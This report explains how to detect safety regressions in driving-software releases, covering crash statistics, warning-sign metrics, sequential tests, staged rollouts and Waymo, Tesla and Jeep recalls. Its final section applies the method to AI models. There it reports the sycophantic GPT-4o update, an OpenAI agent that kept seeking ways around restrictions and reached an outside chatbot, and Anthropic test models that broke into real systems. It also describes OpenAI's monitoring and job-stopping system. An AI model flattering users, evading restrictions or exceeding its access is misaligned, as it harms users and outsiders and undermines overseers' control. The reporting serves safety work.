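Showing that Waymo differs from human drivers takes far less driving than showing that two Waymo versions differ from each other. Humans drive billions of miles in the same cities, so their crash rate is well known, and about 2 million Waymo miles would usually be enough to detect an 82% difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a peer-reviewed comparison at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. Detecting a doubling of the crash rate between two versions would take about 68 million miles in total, and detecting a 10% rise would take nearly 5 billion, or 24 years of driving for the whole fleet.

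Waymo says its published comparison combines all its software releases because dividing the miles into smaller portions would reduce the statistical power, meaning the chance of detecting a real difference. It also says it has too few miles to test for a change in deaths alone. The company relies on its safety framework to judge new releases and uses the crash record as a later check.

Combining the releases can hide the kind of regression that retraining causes. Cyclists were injured in nine of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes. An update that doubled cyclist crashes would raise the total by only 5%. Even if Waymo looked at cyclist crashes separately, it would need almost seven years of driving by its fleet to detect the doubling.

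An outsider also can't simply compare one quarter with the previous ones. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles with 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. The June figures imply a rate of about 0.54 for the following three months, which is about 24% lower. But the human benchmark for the roads Waymo used appears to have fallen by about 18% over the same period, from 3.91 to about 3.2. Unless Waymo revised its data, its cars were driving in places where people crash less, which could explain most of the improvement.

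Other companies have to report crashes but not the distance their cars drive, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

### Counting warning signs instead

Events that often precede crashes, such as hard braking, near misses and takeovers by the driver, are much more common than crashes. If one of these occurs every 1,000 km, each group needs to drive only 23,000 km for the trial to detect a doubling in their rate. The 50 company cars would take less than three weeks.

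The shorter test also causes far fewer injuries. Suppose the new version doubles injury crashes too, from the human rate of 2.3 per million km. Over 23,000 km, it would cause 0.05 extra injury crashes on average, compared with 23 if the team waited to detect the difference from injury crashes alone.

One per 1,000 km is a plausible frequency for some events. The 100-car study recorded a year of everyday driving around Washington, DC, covering about 2 million miles. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* uses 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes from the study, after removing incomplete records. That is 11 near-crashes for every crash, or one near-crash per 4,200 km. At that rate, the 50 cars would need about 11 weeks.

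Takeovers can be much rarer when test drivers supervise a mature system. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the lowest rate any company reported in California in 2019 was 76 per million miles, or about one per 21,000 km. The 50 cars would need about a year to detect a doubling of that rate.

These times are too short, because the formula assumes that events are independent, but a few drivers may produce most of the hard braking. Suppose the standard deviation of braking rates across cars is half the average rate. With 25 cars in each group, chance differences between the groups' averages would have a standard deviation of about 14% of the average rate. The trial could not then reliably detect a 10% rise, however long the cars drove. The team would need more cars or would have to compare each car's rate with its own rate before the trial.

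### How well warning signs predict crashes

A rise in warning signs such as hard braking matters only if it means more crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google, is one of the largest studies of this link. It compared hard braking, detected through Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes on individual stretches of road in California and Virginia. One stretch near San Francisco, where drivers leaving and joining a motorway cross paths within 100 metres, had more than 80 crashes and over 70 times the average hard-braking rate for the state's motorways.

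After allowing for road type, number of lanes and other characteristics, roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states. The link was statistically significant in both but much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the logarithms are natural, a road with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1% more in California. A carmaker that doubled its estimate of crashes whenever hard braking doubled would therefore greatly overestimate the increase in both states.

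The study also compares different roads, whereas a trial compares software on the same roads. Drivers brake hard at a badly designed junction because the junction is dangerous. A new driving model might brake hard because it mistakes shadows for obstacles. That is unpleasant for passengers and risky for the car behind, but it is a different danger from a bad junction. Failing to detect a pedestrian is a worse error, and because the model then doesn't brake at all, hard braking could fall while crashes rise.

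Li, Shahane and colleagues cite two conditions from earlier research for using near-crashes in place of crashes. Both kinds of event should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. A team can check the first condition by reviewing recordings of near-crashes and asking what would have turned each into a collision. The second is harder to check for new software, because the team can't establish the correlation without data on crashes under that software.

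Takeovers are an even weaker guide to safety. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reviews studies that found only 0.5–0.8% of takeovers in California's test data from 2014 to 2017 led to a crash. In the data up to 2016, only 23% of crashes involved a takeover.

The takeover rate also depends on the driver. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that takeovers may become rarer as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the software hasn't changed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) rejects the takeover rate as a safety indicator. It distinguishes takeovers that the car requests after detecting a fault from those that the driver starts, and argues that analysts must consider how the software, the driver's supervision and the car's safety systems change together. A trial should at least count the two kinds of takeover separately, because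 the total may fall if the new model no longer detects its own mistakes and so requests fewer takeovers.

The number of near-crashes also depends on how they are defined. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* explains that researchers use such different thresholds that the same recordings can yield different counts. One definition requires only gentle braking of 1.5 m/s² together with some sideways acceleration. Another includes any moment when the car is less than 0.6 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The team should settle on a definition before the trial, because otherwise it could choose the threshold that makes the new version look best. It should also count near-crashes using sensors that work identically in both groups.

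If the new model halves the number of near-crashes, but each one is three times as likely to end in a collision because the car reacts later, crashes rise by 50%. So the team should also measure how severe the near-crashes are, for example by how many seconds from impact the car was when it began to brake. Warning signs are good reasons to stop a trial and investigate, but a fall in them isn't enough to show that the new version is safer.

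### Why weekly checks cause false alarms

Because people may be getting hurt, the team should check the data during the trial. But an ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the team uses it once, because each further look can produce a false alarm. If the two versions are equally safe, five evenly spaced looks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%, and 20 looks raise it to about 25%.

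*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes this problem at Netflix. Engineers comparing new releases with old ones wanted to catch faults early, so they repeatedly ran significance tests designed to be used once. Testing only once also has drawbacks, since an early test may miss a small fault and a late one lets a large fault do harm in the meantime.

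Sequential tests solve this by setting a stricter standard that allows for all the looks. The oldest is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* presents for counts of rare harms. After each look, the team calculates how much better the data fit a raised rate than the old one:

LLR = x ln r − (r − 1)λ

Here x is the number of crashes in the treatment group, λ is the number expected at the old rate, r is the rate ratio the team wants to detect, and LLR is the log likelihood ratio. For r = 2, each crash adds 0.69 to the LLR and each expected crash subtracts 1. If the team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a doubling, it stops the trial for harm when the LLR reaches 2.77 and concludes that the rate hasn't doubled when the LLR falls to −1.56.

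Suppose the old rate is one crash per million km. Seven crashes in the first 2 million km would stop the trial for harm, because 7 × 0.69 − 2 = 2.85, which is past the stopping threshold. If the rate has really doubled, the test takes 5 to 6 million km on average, while a test that checks the data only once needs about 9 million for the same error rates. Stopping earlier means fewer people are hurt, and the team can check the figures as often as it likes.

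Wald's test requires the team to choose r in advance. Researchers who monitor vaccines often use a variant called MaxSPRT, which estimates r from the data at each look. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that they calculate the threshold before monitoring starts, from the number of looks and the amount of data expected at each one. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied the method monthly. Vaccine monitoring resembles a vehicle trial because both involve rare harms and a product already in use.

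A team that plans only a few looks at the data can instead divide its 5% chance of a false alarm among them, which statisticians call alpha spending. With five looks, the O'Brien–Fleming method makes it almost impossible to stop at the first, while Pocock's method lets the team stop at any look where the p-value is below about 0.016. Pocock's method is better for detecting harm because the team can stop a very dangerous version early.

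Vaccine monitoring has also revealed problems that changing the threshold can't fix. When the team that built the American monitoring system tested it on two kinds of whooping cough vaccine, the older kind seemed to cause fewer seizures, contrary to earlier trials. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to strong trends in the recorded seizure rates, most likely due to better data collection. Similarly, a carmaker that compares new software with last year's crash record may mistake better crash detection for worse driving. A control group that drives during the same weeks avoids this error, provided both versions record crashes equally well.

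Crash records can also change after a look. Someone may report neck pain a week after a collision, and Waymo marks the severity of some crashes as unknown until it obtains the police report. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential methods usually assume that data from earlier tests stay fixed. The team should therefore keep a dated copy of the data used for each look. It should also count a possible injury as an injury until it knows otherwise, using the same rule for both groups.

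Lindon and colleagues test the whole distribution of delays before a Netflix film starts, because the longest delays can get worse while the average stays the same. A driving model may likewise brake as gently as before on average but brake very hard more often. The Netflix method also ends a test when any remaining difference is too small to matter, because a sequential test that stops only for harm could run forever.

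### Stopping before the result is significant

Even a sequential test may be too slow to protect people. If two groups drive equally far, the smallest result that reaches significance in an ordinary two-sided test is six crashes with the new version and none with the old. A team that waits for significance therefore accepts at least six crashes, however bad the software is.

The trial plan should include a harm limit, a number of crashes at which the trial stops whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Significance is a standard for concluding that safety has changed, and stopping a trial requires much less evidence. An unnecessary stop delays the team by some weeks and requires an investigation, but someone may die if the trial continues without good reason.

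Suppose the team expects one injury crash in the treatment group during the trial if the new version is as safe as the old one, and decides to stop the trial if a third occurs.

| True rate with the new version | Chance of reaching the limit |
|---|---|
| Same as the old version | 8% |
| Twice as high | 32% |
| Five times as high | 88% |

The limit stops a very dangerous version before it causes a fourth crash, but it also has an 8% chance of interrupting a harmless trial. It would miss most doublings of the crash rate, so the team also needs to set limits on warning signs. *Sequential Event Rate Monitoring*, which concerns medical trials, recommends deriving such limits from the expected frequency of harm and the smallest increase that the trial must catch. The team has to choose the limits before the first car receives the software, because after two crashes it will be tempted to find reasons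 not to count them.

A single crash should sometimes be enough to stop the trial. If a recording shows that the new model drove towards a clearly visible pedestrian without braking, and the old model brakes in a simulation of the same scene, engineers have found a fault and don't need another crash to confirm it.

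## Widening the release, stopping it and going back

A trial that ends without reaching its harm limit may still have missed a fault, because the cars may not have driven far enough for it to appear. A carmaker therefore widens a release in stages. Each stage should be large enough to expose faults too rare to appear in the previous one, but small enough that the team can stop it before a fault affects many people.

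### What each stage can reveal

Suppose a new driving model brakes without cause once per 100,000 km. In the first stage, 100 cars each drive 50 km a day, which adds up to 35,000 km a week. The chance that the fault appears at least once is:

P = 1 − e^(−d/f)

Here d is the cars' combined driving distance and f is the average distance between occurrences. The chance of seeing the fault is 30% after one week and 75% after four weeks, so even a four-week stage would miss a quarter of such faults.

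The team also has to notice the fault when it happens. If drivers and the cars' logs together catch only half the occurrences, the chances fall to 16% and 50%. The formula assumes that the fault is equally likely in all driving conditions. If it appears only in snow, a stage in July won't reveal it, however many cars take part.

A larger first stage would reveal the fault sooner but do more harm afterwards, because more cars would keep driving while the team recognized the fault and halted the release. The table shows a possible schedule for a carmaker with 500,000 cars, each driving 50 km a day. The last column shows how often the fault in the example would occur if the team took two days to halt the release.

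| Stage | Cars | Duration | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing | Occurrences in a two-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained test drivers | 20 | 4 weeks | One per 9,300 km | 0.02 |
| First customers | 100 | 4 weeks | One per 47,000 km | 0.1 |
| Larger group | 1,000 | 2 weeks | One per 230,000 km | 1 |
| 1% of the fleet | 5,000 | 4 weeks | One per 2.3 million km | 5 |
| 10% of the fleet | 50,000 | 4 weeks | One per 23 million km | 50 |
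| Whole fleet | 500,000 | – | – | 500 |

A stage should last a whole number of weeks, since people drive differently at weekends. If the operating domain includes snow, the team can keep the new version switched off in snow until a winter stage has tested it.

### Guardrail metrics and the power to halt

A guardrail metric is a fleet measurement that must not get worse during a trial, even if other measurements improve. For a driving model, these would include interventions by the runtime guard, braking without an obstacle and missed computing deadlines. The team should also measure functions the update was not supposed to change, such as keeping the motor running.

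Besides a limit for each metric, the team should set a minimum share of cars that must report. If a tenth of the treatment cars stop sending data, the remaining figures may look good only because the cars with the worst problems are missing.

One engineer on duty should be able to halt a stage at any hour, and the monitoring system should do so automatically when a metric passes its limit. Resuming should require a review by several people. Waymo divides its decisions in a similar way, according to its roadworks filing with NHTSA. Its Field Safety Committee restricted motorway driving on May 19, 2026, a day after seven cars entered closed lanes. The higher-ranking Safety Board decided on the recall on June 8. If the power to restrict the cars had belonged to the Safety Board alone, they might have kept using motorways for almost three more weeks.

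### What a car does when the order arrives

A halt order can freeze a release, so that no more cars get the new version, or withdraw it from the cars that already have it. Withdrawing a driving model from a moving car takes some care, because a sudden switch in the middle of a bend could cause the crash that the team wants to prevent. A safe sequence would be:

1. The server stops offering the new version, and cars that have downloaded it but not installed it delete it.
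2. Parked cars start their next journey with the production software.
3. A moving car completes its current manoeuvre or safely abandons it. The production software, which has been running in the background, then takes over on a straight stretch of road.
4. If the production software can't take over, a car with driver assistance warns the driver and hands over control. A driverless car finds a safe place to stop.
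5. Each car reports which version it is running, and the team follows up on those that don't.

In driver assistance, the car should also tell the driver about the switch, since the production software may take the next bend differently.

An order to stop the trial can't reach a car in an underground garage, so the permission to run trial software should expire, for example 24 hours after the car's last contact with the server. In the Volvo energy trial, the cars returned to their default values as soon as the connection ended. Under that rule, a car would switch driving models in every long tunnel, so the expiry should take effect only at the start of the next journey.

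### Setting the next stage from a harm budget

A fixed schedule ignores what the team has learned along the way. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, calculate the size of each stage from the results of the earlier ones. The team first chooses a budget B, the most extra harm it will accept over the whole release, and a small probability δ of exceeding it. The method then sets the stages so that:

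P(H > B) ≤ δ

H is the total extra harm, meaning the difference between what happened to the units with the new version and what would have happened to them with the old one. Nobody can observe this directly, so the method estimates it by comparing the two groups. Before each stage, it does the following:

1. It updates its estimate of the average outcome with each version, and of how uncertain those averages are.
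2. It estimates how much of the budget the earlier stages have used.
3. It gives the stage a share of δ. With ten equal stages and δ = 5%, each gets about 0.5%.
4. It finds the largest treatment group that keeps the risk of exceeding the budget within that share, up to half of the available units. If even the smallest group is too risky, nobody gets the new version in that stage.

In a simplified example, a carmaker accepts 20 extra near-collisions in total. The old version has 9 per 100,000 km, and the new version has 11 in a first stage of 100,000 km. The best estimate is 2 extra per 100,000 km, but chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 3. At the 0.5% level, the true figure could be 2.6 standard deviations higher, or about 10 extra per 100,000 km. Since 18 of the 20 extra near-collisions remain, the next stage can cover about 184,000 km, or 131 cars for four weeks.

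If the combined results then show 1 extra near-collision per 100,000 km, the next stage can have about 206 cars. If they show 6 extra, only about 3 near-collisions remain in the budget, and the next stage is limited to 18 cars.

Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases for each of several kinds of data. For four of these kinds, about 1.2% of releases exceeded the budget, well below the 5% allowed. They also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn from group averages. When they reserved part of the budget for later stages, the calculated schedule roughly matched the one LinkedIn's staff had chosen by judgement.

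The method sizes each stage from earlier results, so it failed when the new version's effect got worse at every stage. A driving model's effect could worsen this way if drivers slowly stop watching the road, or if the early stages take place in summer and the later ones in winter.

The method also assumes that the outcomes of one stage are known before the next begins. A website records clicks immediately, but some injuries are reported late. If half of the injuries from a one-week stage are reported after it ends, the method underestimates the harm and makes the next stage too large. The team can wait for late reports before each calculation, or base the budget on guard interventions, which the car records immediately. Deaths are too rare to budget for in this way, so the trial still needs its separate harm limit.

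### Retraining, alerting or rolling back

A model can also get worse without an update, because the world around it changes, such as when a city introduces a new style of lane marking. Engineers call this concept drift. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for choosing how to respond to it.

The system retrains only if three conditions hold: a statistical detector has found a change, at least 70% of the recent cases have known correct answers, and the model's accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount. If the detector has found a change but another condition fails, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model.

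The system first gives a retrained model 20% of the cases, then all of them, while keeping the old model ready. Software engineers call such a trial release a canary. The system rolls back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the input data are corrupted. After a rollback for corrupted data, the system blocks retraining until the data are clean or a long waiting period ends.

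The condition about corrupted data would matter for cars. If workshops fitted a batch of replacement cameras at a slight angle, lane detection would get worse, and this could be mistaken for a change in the roads. Retraining on these images would teach the model to adjust its steering for crooked cameras.

Sadeghian and colleagues expected their procedure never to do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but it did in tests on 13 streams of data, none of them about driving. When retraining cost little, the best policy on almost every stream was to retrain either constantly or whenever the detector found a change. The full procedure beat both of these policies, as well as doing nothing, on only four streams, and only when retraining cost much more. Removing the canary improved the overall score on 11 of the 13 streams.

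That last result is a poor reason to skip the small stage in cars, because the score counted every wrong answer equally and a driving model's worst mistakes can kill people. Moving from 20% to 100% in one step would also be too fast for a vehicle fleet.

The tests show that a careful procedure can be too slow. The system has to detect the change, wait for correct answers and complete both parts of the canary before conditions change again. If that takes eight weeks and a city's roadworks last six, the retrained model arrives after the roadworks have ended. In the meantime, a carmaker can stop the model from driving in the affected places, an option the procedure doesn't include.

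### How real faults came to light

Recall filings show how well such precautions would have worked on faults that reached the road. The last column of the table is based on the calculations that follow it.

| Software | Vehicles | What revealed the fault | Time to correction | Would a smaller stage have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3, October 2021 | 11,728 | Customers' reports | A day and a half for a fix, up to 20 days to reach every car | Very probably, with 1,000 cars |
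| Jeep Wrangler 4xe update, October 2025 | 24,238 | Complaints to the company and the authorities | Interim measure within a week | Very probably, with 1,000 cars |
| Waymo and school buses, August 2025 release | 3,067 | The company's monitoring | Eight weeks from the first known event | About an even chance with 10% of the fleet |
| Waymo and motorway roadworks, 2026 | 3,871 in June, 4,488 in November | Cars in closed lanes | Eleven weeks for an update that proved insufficient | Only in a long stage |
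| Waymo and police directions, 2026 | 4,488 | A collision | Complete two weeks before the recall filing | Very unlikely |

Selected Tesla customers tested Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of the company's driver-assistance system, on public roads. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company sent out an update late on a Saturday. The next morning, customers reported false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking. Claims Journal (2021) identifies the update as version 10.3.

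The fault occurred when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of its two computer chips had been asleep. The chips then failed to communicate properly, and the neural networks that processed the video ran irregularly. The networks sometimes miscalculated the speeds of other vehicles, so the car braked for a danger that didn't exist. A test that always starts with the computer fully awake would miss the fault.

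Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On cars that had, it switched off automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version of the software, or did both. Switching off automatic emergency braking stopped the false alarms but left those drivers without it in a real emergency. By Sunday evening, engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix, which they tested overnight and began sending out on Monday morning.

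Tesla received 39 reports that may relate to the fault, about one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes. At that rate, a stage of 100 cars would have had a 28% chance of producing at least one report over the same period, and a stage of 1,000 cars a 96% chance. Limiting the update to early testers protected Tesla's other customers, but the group was about ten times larger than needed to reveal this fault.

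WardsAuto describes the Jeep update, which owners installed on Friday, October 10, 2025, as an infotainment update. It did not involve AI or automated driving. According to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the update disrupted communication with the processor that controls the hybrid drive. That processor could reset while the car was moving, and the car then lost power.

By the following Tuesday, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints, about one for every 120 vehicles. At that rate, a stage of 1,000 vehicles would have produced about eight complaints in those four days. The company had also been receiving reports since Friday but did not open an investigation until Tuesday, the day NHTSA called. A smaller stage helps only if someone is reading the reports, including at weekends. A guardrail metric for sudden loss of power could have halted the release without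 relying on complaints.

The clearest published example of a regression in driving software involves Waymo's cars and school buses. Waymo had long designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus now calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this did not happen before that release.

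The release dates from August 20, and Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September. The first known event was on September 22, and 12 traffic citations followed through mid-November. At that rate, a four-week stage with a tenth of the fleet would have had a 48% chance of revealing the fault. Closed-loop simulation was a better opportunity to catch it, if the tests included a scenario with a stopped school bus that the old version handled correctly.

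Comparing an old version of Waymo's software with a new one would not have revealed the roadworks fault. The June recall covered all of Waymo's motorway-capable software going back to March 2022, so cars in both groups would have driven into closed lanes. Waymo's update, sent out between June 16 and 29, helped cars recognise roadworks better and made them slow down when they might be inside them. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help.

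The incidents described in the November filing began in October, about three months after the last car received the update. There were 11 in 40 days, but three cars entered the same roadworks on November 9, so the incidents occurred on at most nine separate occasions. A tenth of the fleet would have had about a 59% chance of at least one incident in those 40 days.

A day after the incident with those three cars, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder. Rivers reported that California's motor vehicle department called the driverless motorway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". When Waymo filed its new recall, it was still working on the software and was relying only on the motorway ban to prevent further cases.

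**Waymo and police directions.** Waymo filed this recall on the same day (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). According to Claims Journal, a police officer directed a Waymo car through a junction, something then blocked the car's view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo completed the software update on November 6.

A small stage would almost certainly have missed this combination of events. Engineers could search for similar faults in simulation by hiding the officer at different moments and checking whether the car still behaves safely.

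### When a car can't go back

A carmaker can't always roll back a bad update. The car has to be reachable, and usually parked, before it can install the old version. Tesla had a correction ready on October 25, 2021, but couldn't confirm until November 12 that every car had it. The faulty Jeep software ran in the module that connects the car to the mobile network. FCA US could prevent further power losses by changing a setting on its servers, but if an update disabled this module, the carmaker couldn't undo it over that network.

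The new version may also have changed data that the old version needs. Suppose the new version stores a camera's angle in radians, where the old version used degrees. An angle of 2 degrees becomes 0.035, and after a rollback the old version reads this as 0.035 degrees. It then places an object 50 metres ahead about 1.7 metres too far to one side, roughly half a lane. To prevent this, the update can leave the old data untouched and write its own copy. The team should also test the rollback on cars that have run the new version for several weeks, because cars that have only just installed it may not yet contain any changed data.

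Several control units may have to return to their old software versions together. If five of six units do so and the sixth fails to, the car has a combination of versions that nobody has tested. It should not start a drive with automated functions until all six units have matching versions.

The old version may also be dangerous. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles that could hit chains, gates and similar barriers because they ran software from before November 7, 2024. Rolling back to that software would bring back the defect. A carmaker should keep a list of versions that are still safe to return to, and remove a version as soon as anyone finds a serious defect in it.

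Waymo had no earlier software version known to be free of the flood and roadworks faults, so it restricted where its cars could drive. The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). A taxi company can impose such limits easily because it owns the cars and chooses their routes. A maker of private cars can switch off driver assistance on motorways, but customers who paid for the function may object, and some will be partway through a long journey.

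Waymo could perhaps have rolled back its software to remove the school bus fault, because the earlier release had not shown it. The company didn't explain in its filing why it waited for a correction instead. Engineers didn't identify the cause until October, and the earlier release may have been worse in other ways. A team can decide faster whether to roll back if it has compared the two versions' risks before the release.

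### Releasing the correction

A correction is another update and can introduce new faults. Releasing it slowly limits that risk, but cars still waiting for it keep the original fault for longer. Tesla tested its correction for one night and then began sending it to all affected cars. Waymo released its school bus correction over 12 days.

The team can avoid most of this conflict by first withdrawing the faulty version or switching off the affected function. The other cars can then wait safely while the correction goes through its own stages.

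It also has to check that the correction worked. Claims Journal reported that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether Waymo's school bus update had solved the problem, because most of the known violations had happened after the update. The 13 known violations before the update amount to about 1.6 a week. To show with 95% confidence that an update has cut that rate by at least 90%, the whole fleet would have to drive for about 18 weeks, not counting school holidays, without another violation.

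## Using the method for AI models outside vehicles

Like carmakers, developers of chatbots and software agents can change a model's behaviour in ways they didn't intend when they retrain it. A software agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or sending emails. These developers also use offline tests, A/B tests and staged releases. Their models usually run on the company's own computers, so they can replace a model without waiting for a car to be parked. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, have published accounts of releases and tests that went wrong.

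### A chatbot update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had trained the update by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct and safe, and the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

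The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the release tests didn't measure it. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update.

The A/B test used measures such as users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the chatbot. These measures can't reliably separate answers that help users from answers that merely please them. OpenAI had also used ratings to train the model, so the test partly checked whether the model had learned to earn good ratings. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. A carmaker would make the same mistake if it trained a driving model to avoid takeovers and then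 judged it by how rarely drivers took over.

A trial catches only the harms its metrics measure. To catch the sycophancy, OpenAI could have given both versions a few thousand messages in which a user describes a bad plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and counted how often each version encouraged it. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the A/B results looked good.

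OpenAI released the update quickly, starting on Thursday, April 24, and finishing the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which it spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

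If OpenAI had held the update at 1% of users until Sunday, about 5 million weekly users would have had it instead of up to 500 million. The pause would have helped only if staff had read what those users wrote, because the problem had not shown up in the A/B metrics.

### Stages based on access

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the process of releasing a model to the public into three stages. The table is based on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

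| Stage | Where the model works | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | On isolated computers without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In employees' daily work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Training the model to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | With the public, in many more tasks and settings | The same training and filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

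The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The order of the stages resembles the one for vehicles, but while a carmaker lowers the risk by starting with trained drivers, OpenAI raises it by extending use of the model to employees, because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its models.

Limited internal use can reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that could work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before it let employees use the agent again. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old cases, the new safeguards caught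 considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. The agent doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay, so this is weaker evidence than the same result on fixed recordings.

OpenAI also needed a fast way to stop research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

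1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and sends Control Room the number of any job that should stop.
2. When the job next requests output, the computers running the model check whether it still has permission.
3. If it doesn't, they refuse the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because they keep a temporary copy of the permissions.

If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers reject all such requests until it works again. OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system with its own procedures for withdrawing a model.

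The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The monitoring system now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

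### When the test does the harm

A test can harm outsiders even if the company never releases the model. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Before releasing its Claude models, the company tests how well they can break into computer systems. The test instructions described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models broke into other organisations' real systems. In July, Anthropic had attributed the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests.

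The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in released versions. Testers normally leave these out when they want to measure a model's full ability. The test therefore depended on isolation alone, which had failed. Uber's test car in 2018 likewise depended on its safety driver alone.

On the Volvo truck, the researchers gave the trial software no access to the controls. Testers of an agent should similarly block its connections through settings outside the test environment, because telling a model that it is isolated doesn't isolate it. Before every run, they should check the block by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment.

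Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic instead found the incidents later by searching its records. It found three in a search of about 141,000 test records but missed a fourth, from January 2026, which it found in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Better isolation would not prevent every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

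Anthropic's other tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In July, the company thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this, despite considerable evidence against it. When the company recreated one scenario in an actual simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was now true. The 30% figure may therefore be a poor estimate of how often they would do so on a real network.

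### Silent running for answers and tasks

These cases involve most parts of the vehicle procedure, but the parts don't work equally well for chatbots and agents.

| Part of the procedure | Driving model | Chatbot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Tests first moves | Tests single answers | Tests first steps |
| Limits on action | Speeds, distances and roads | Filters on requests and answers | Permissions and isolated computers |
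| Fallback | Must take over while the car is moving | The old model, or no answer | A pause, which may leave the task half done |
| Rollback | Can take weeks to reach every car | Can take a day or less | Restores the model but not what it changed |
| Sample size | Small for crashes | Large for common faults, small for rare misuse | Smaller, because one task can take hours |

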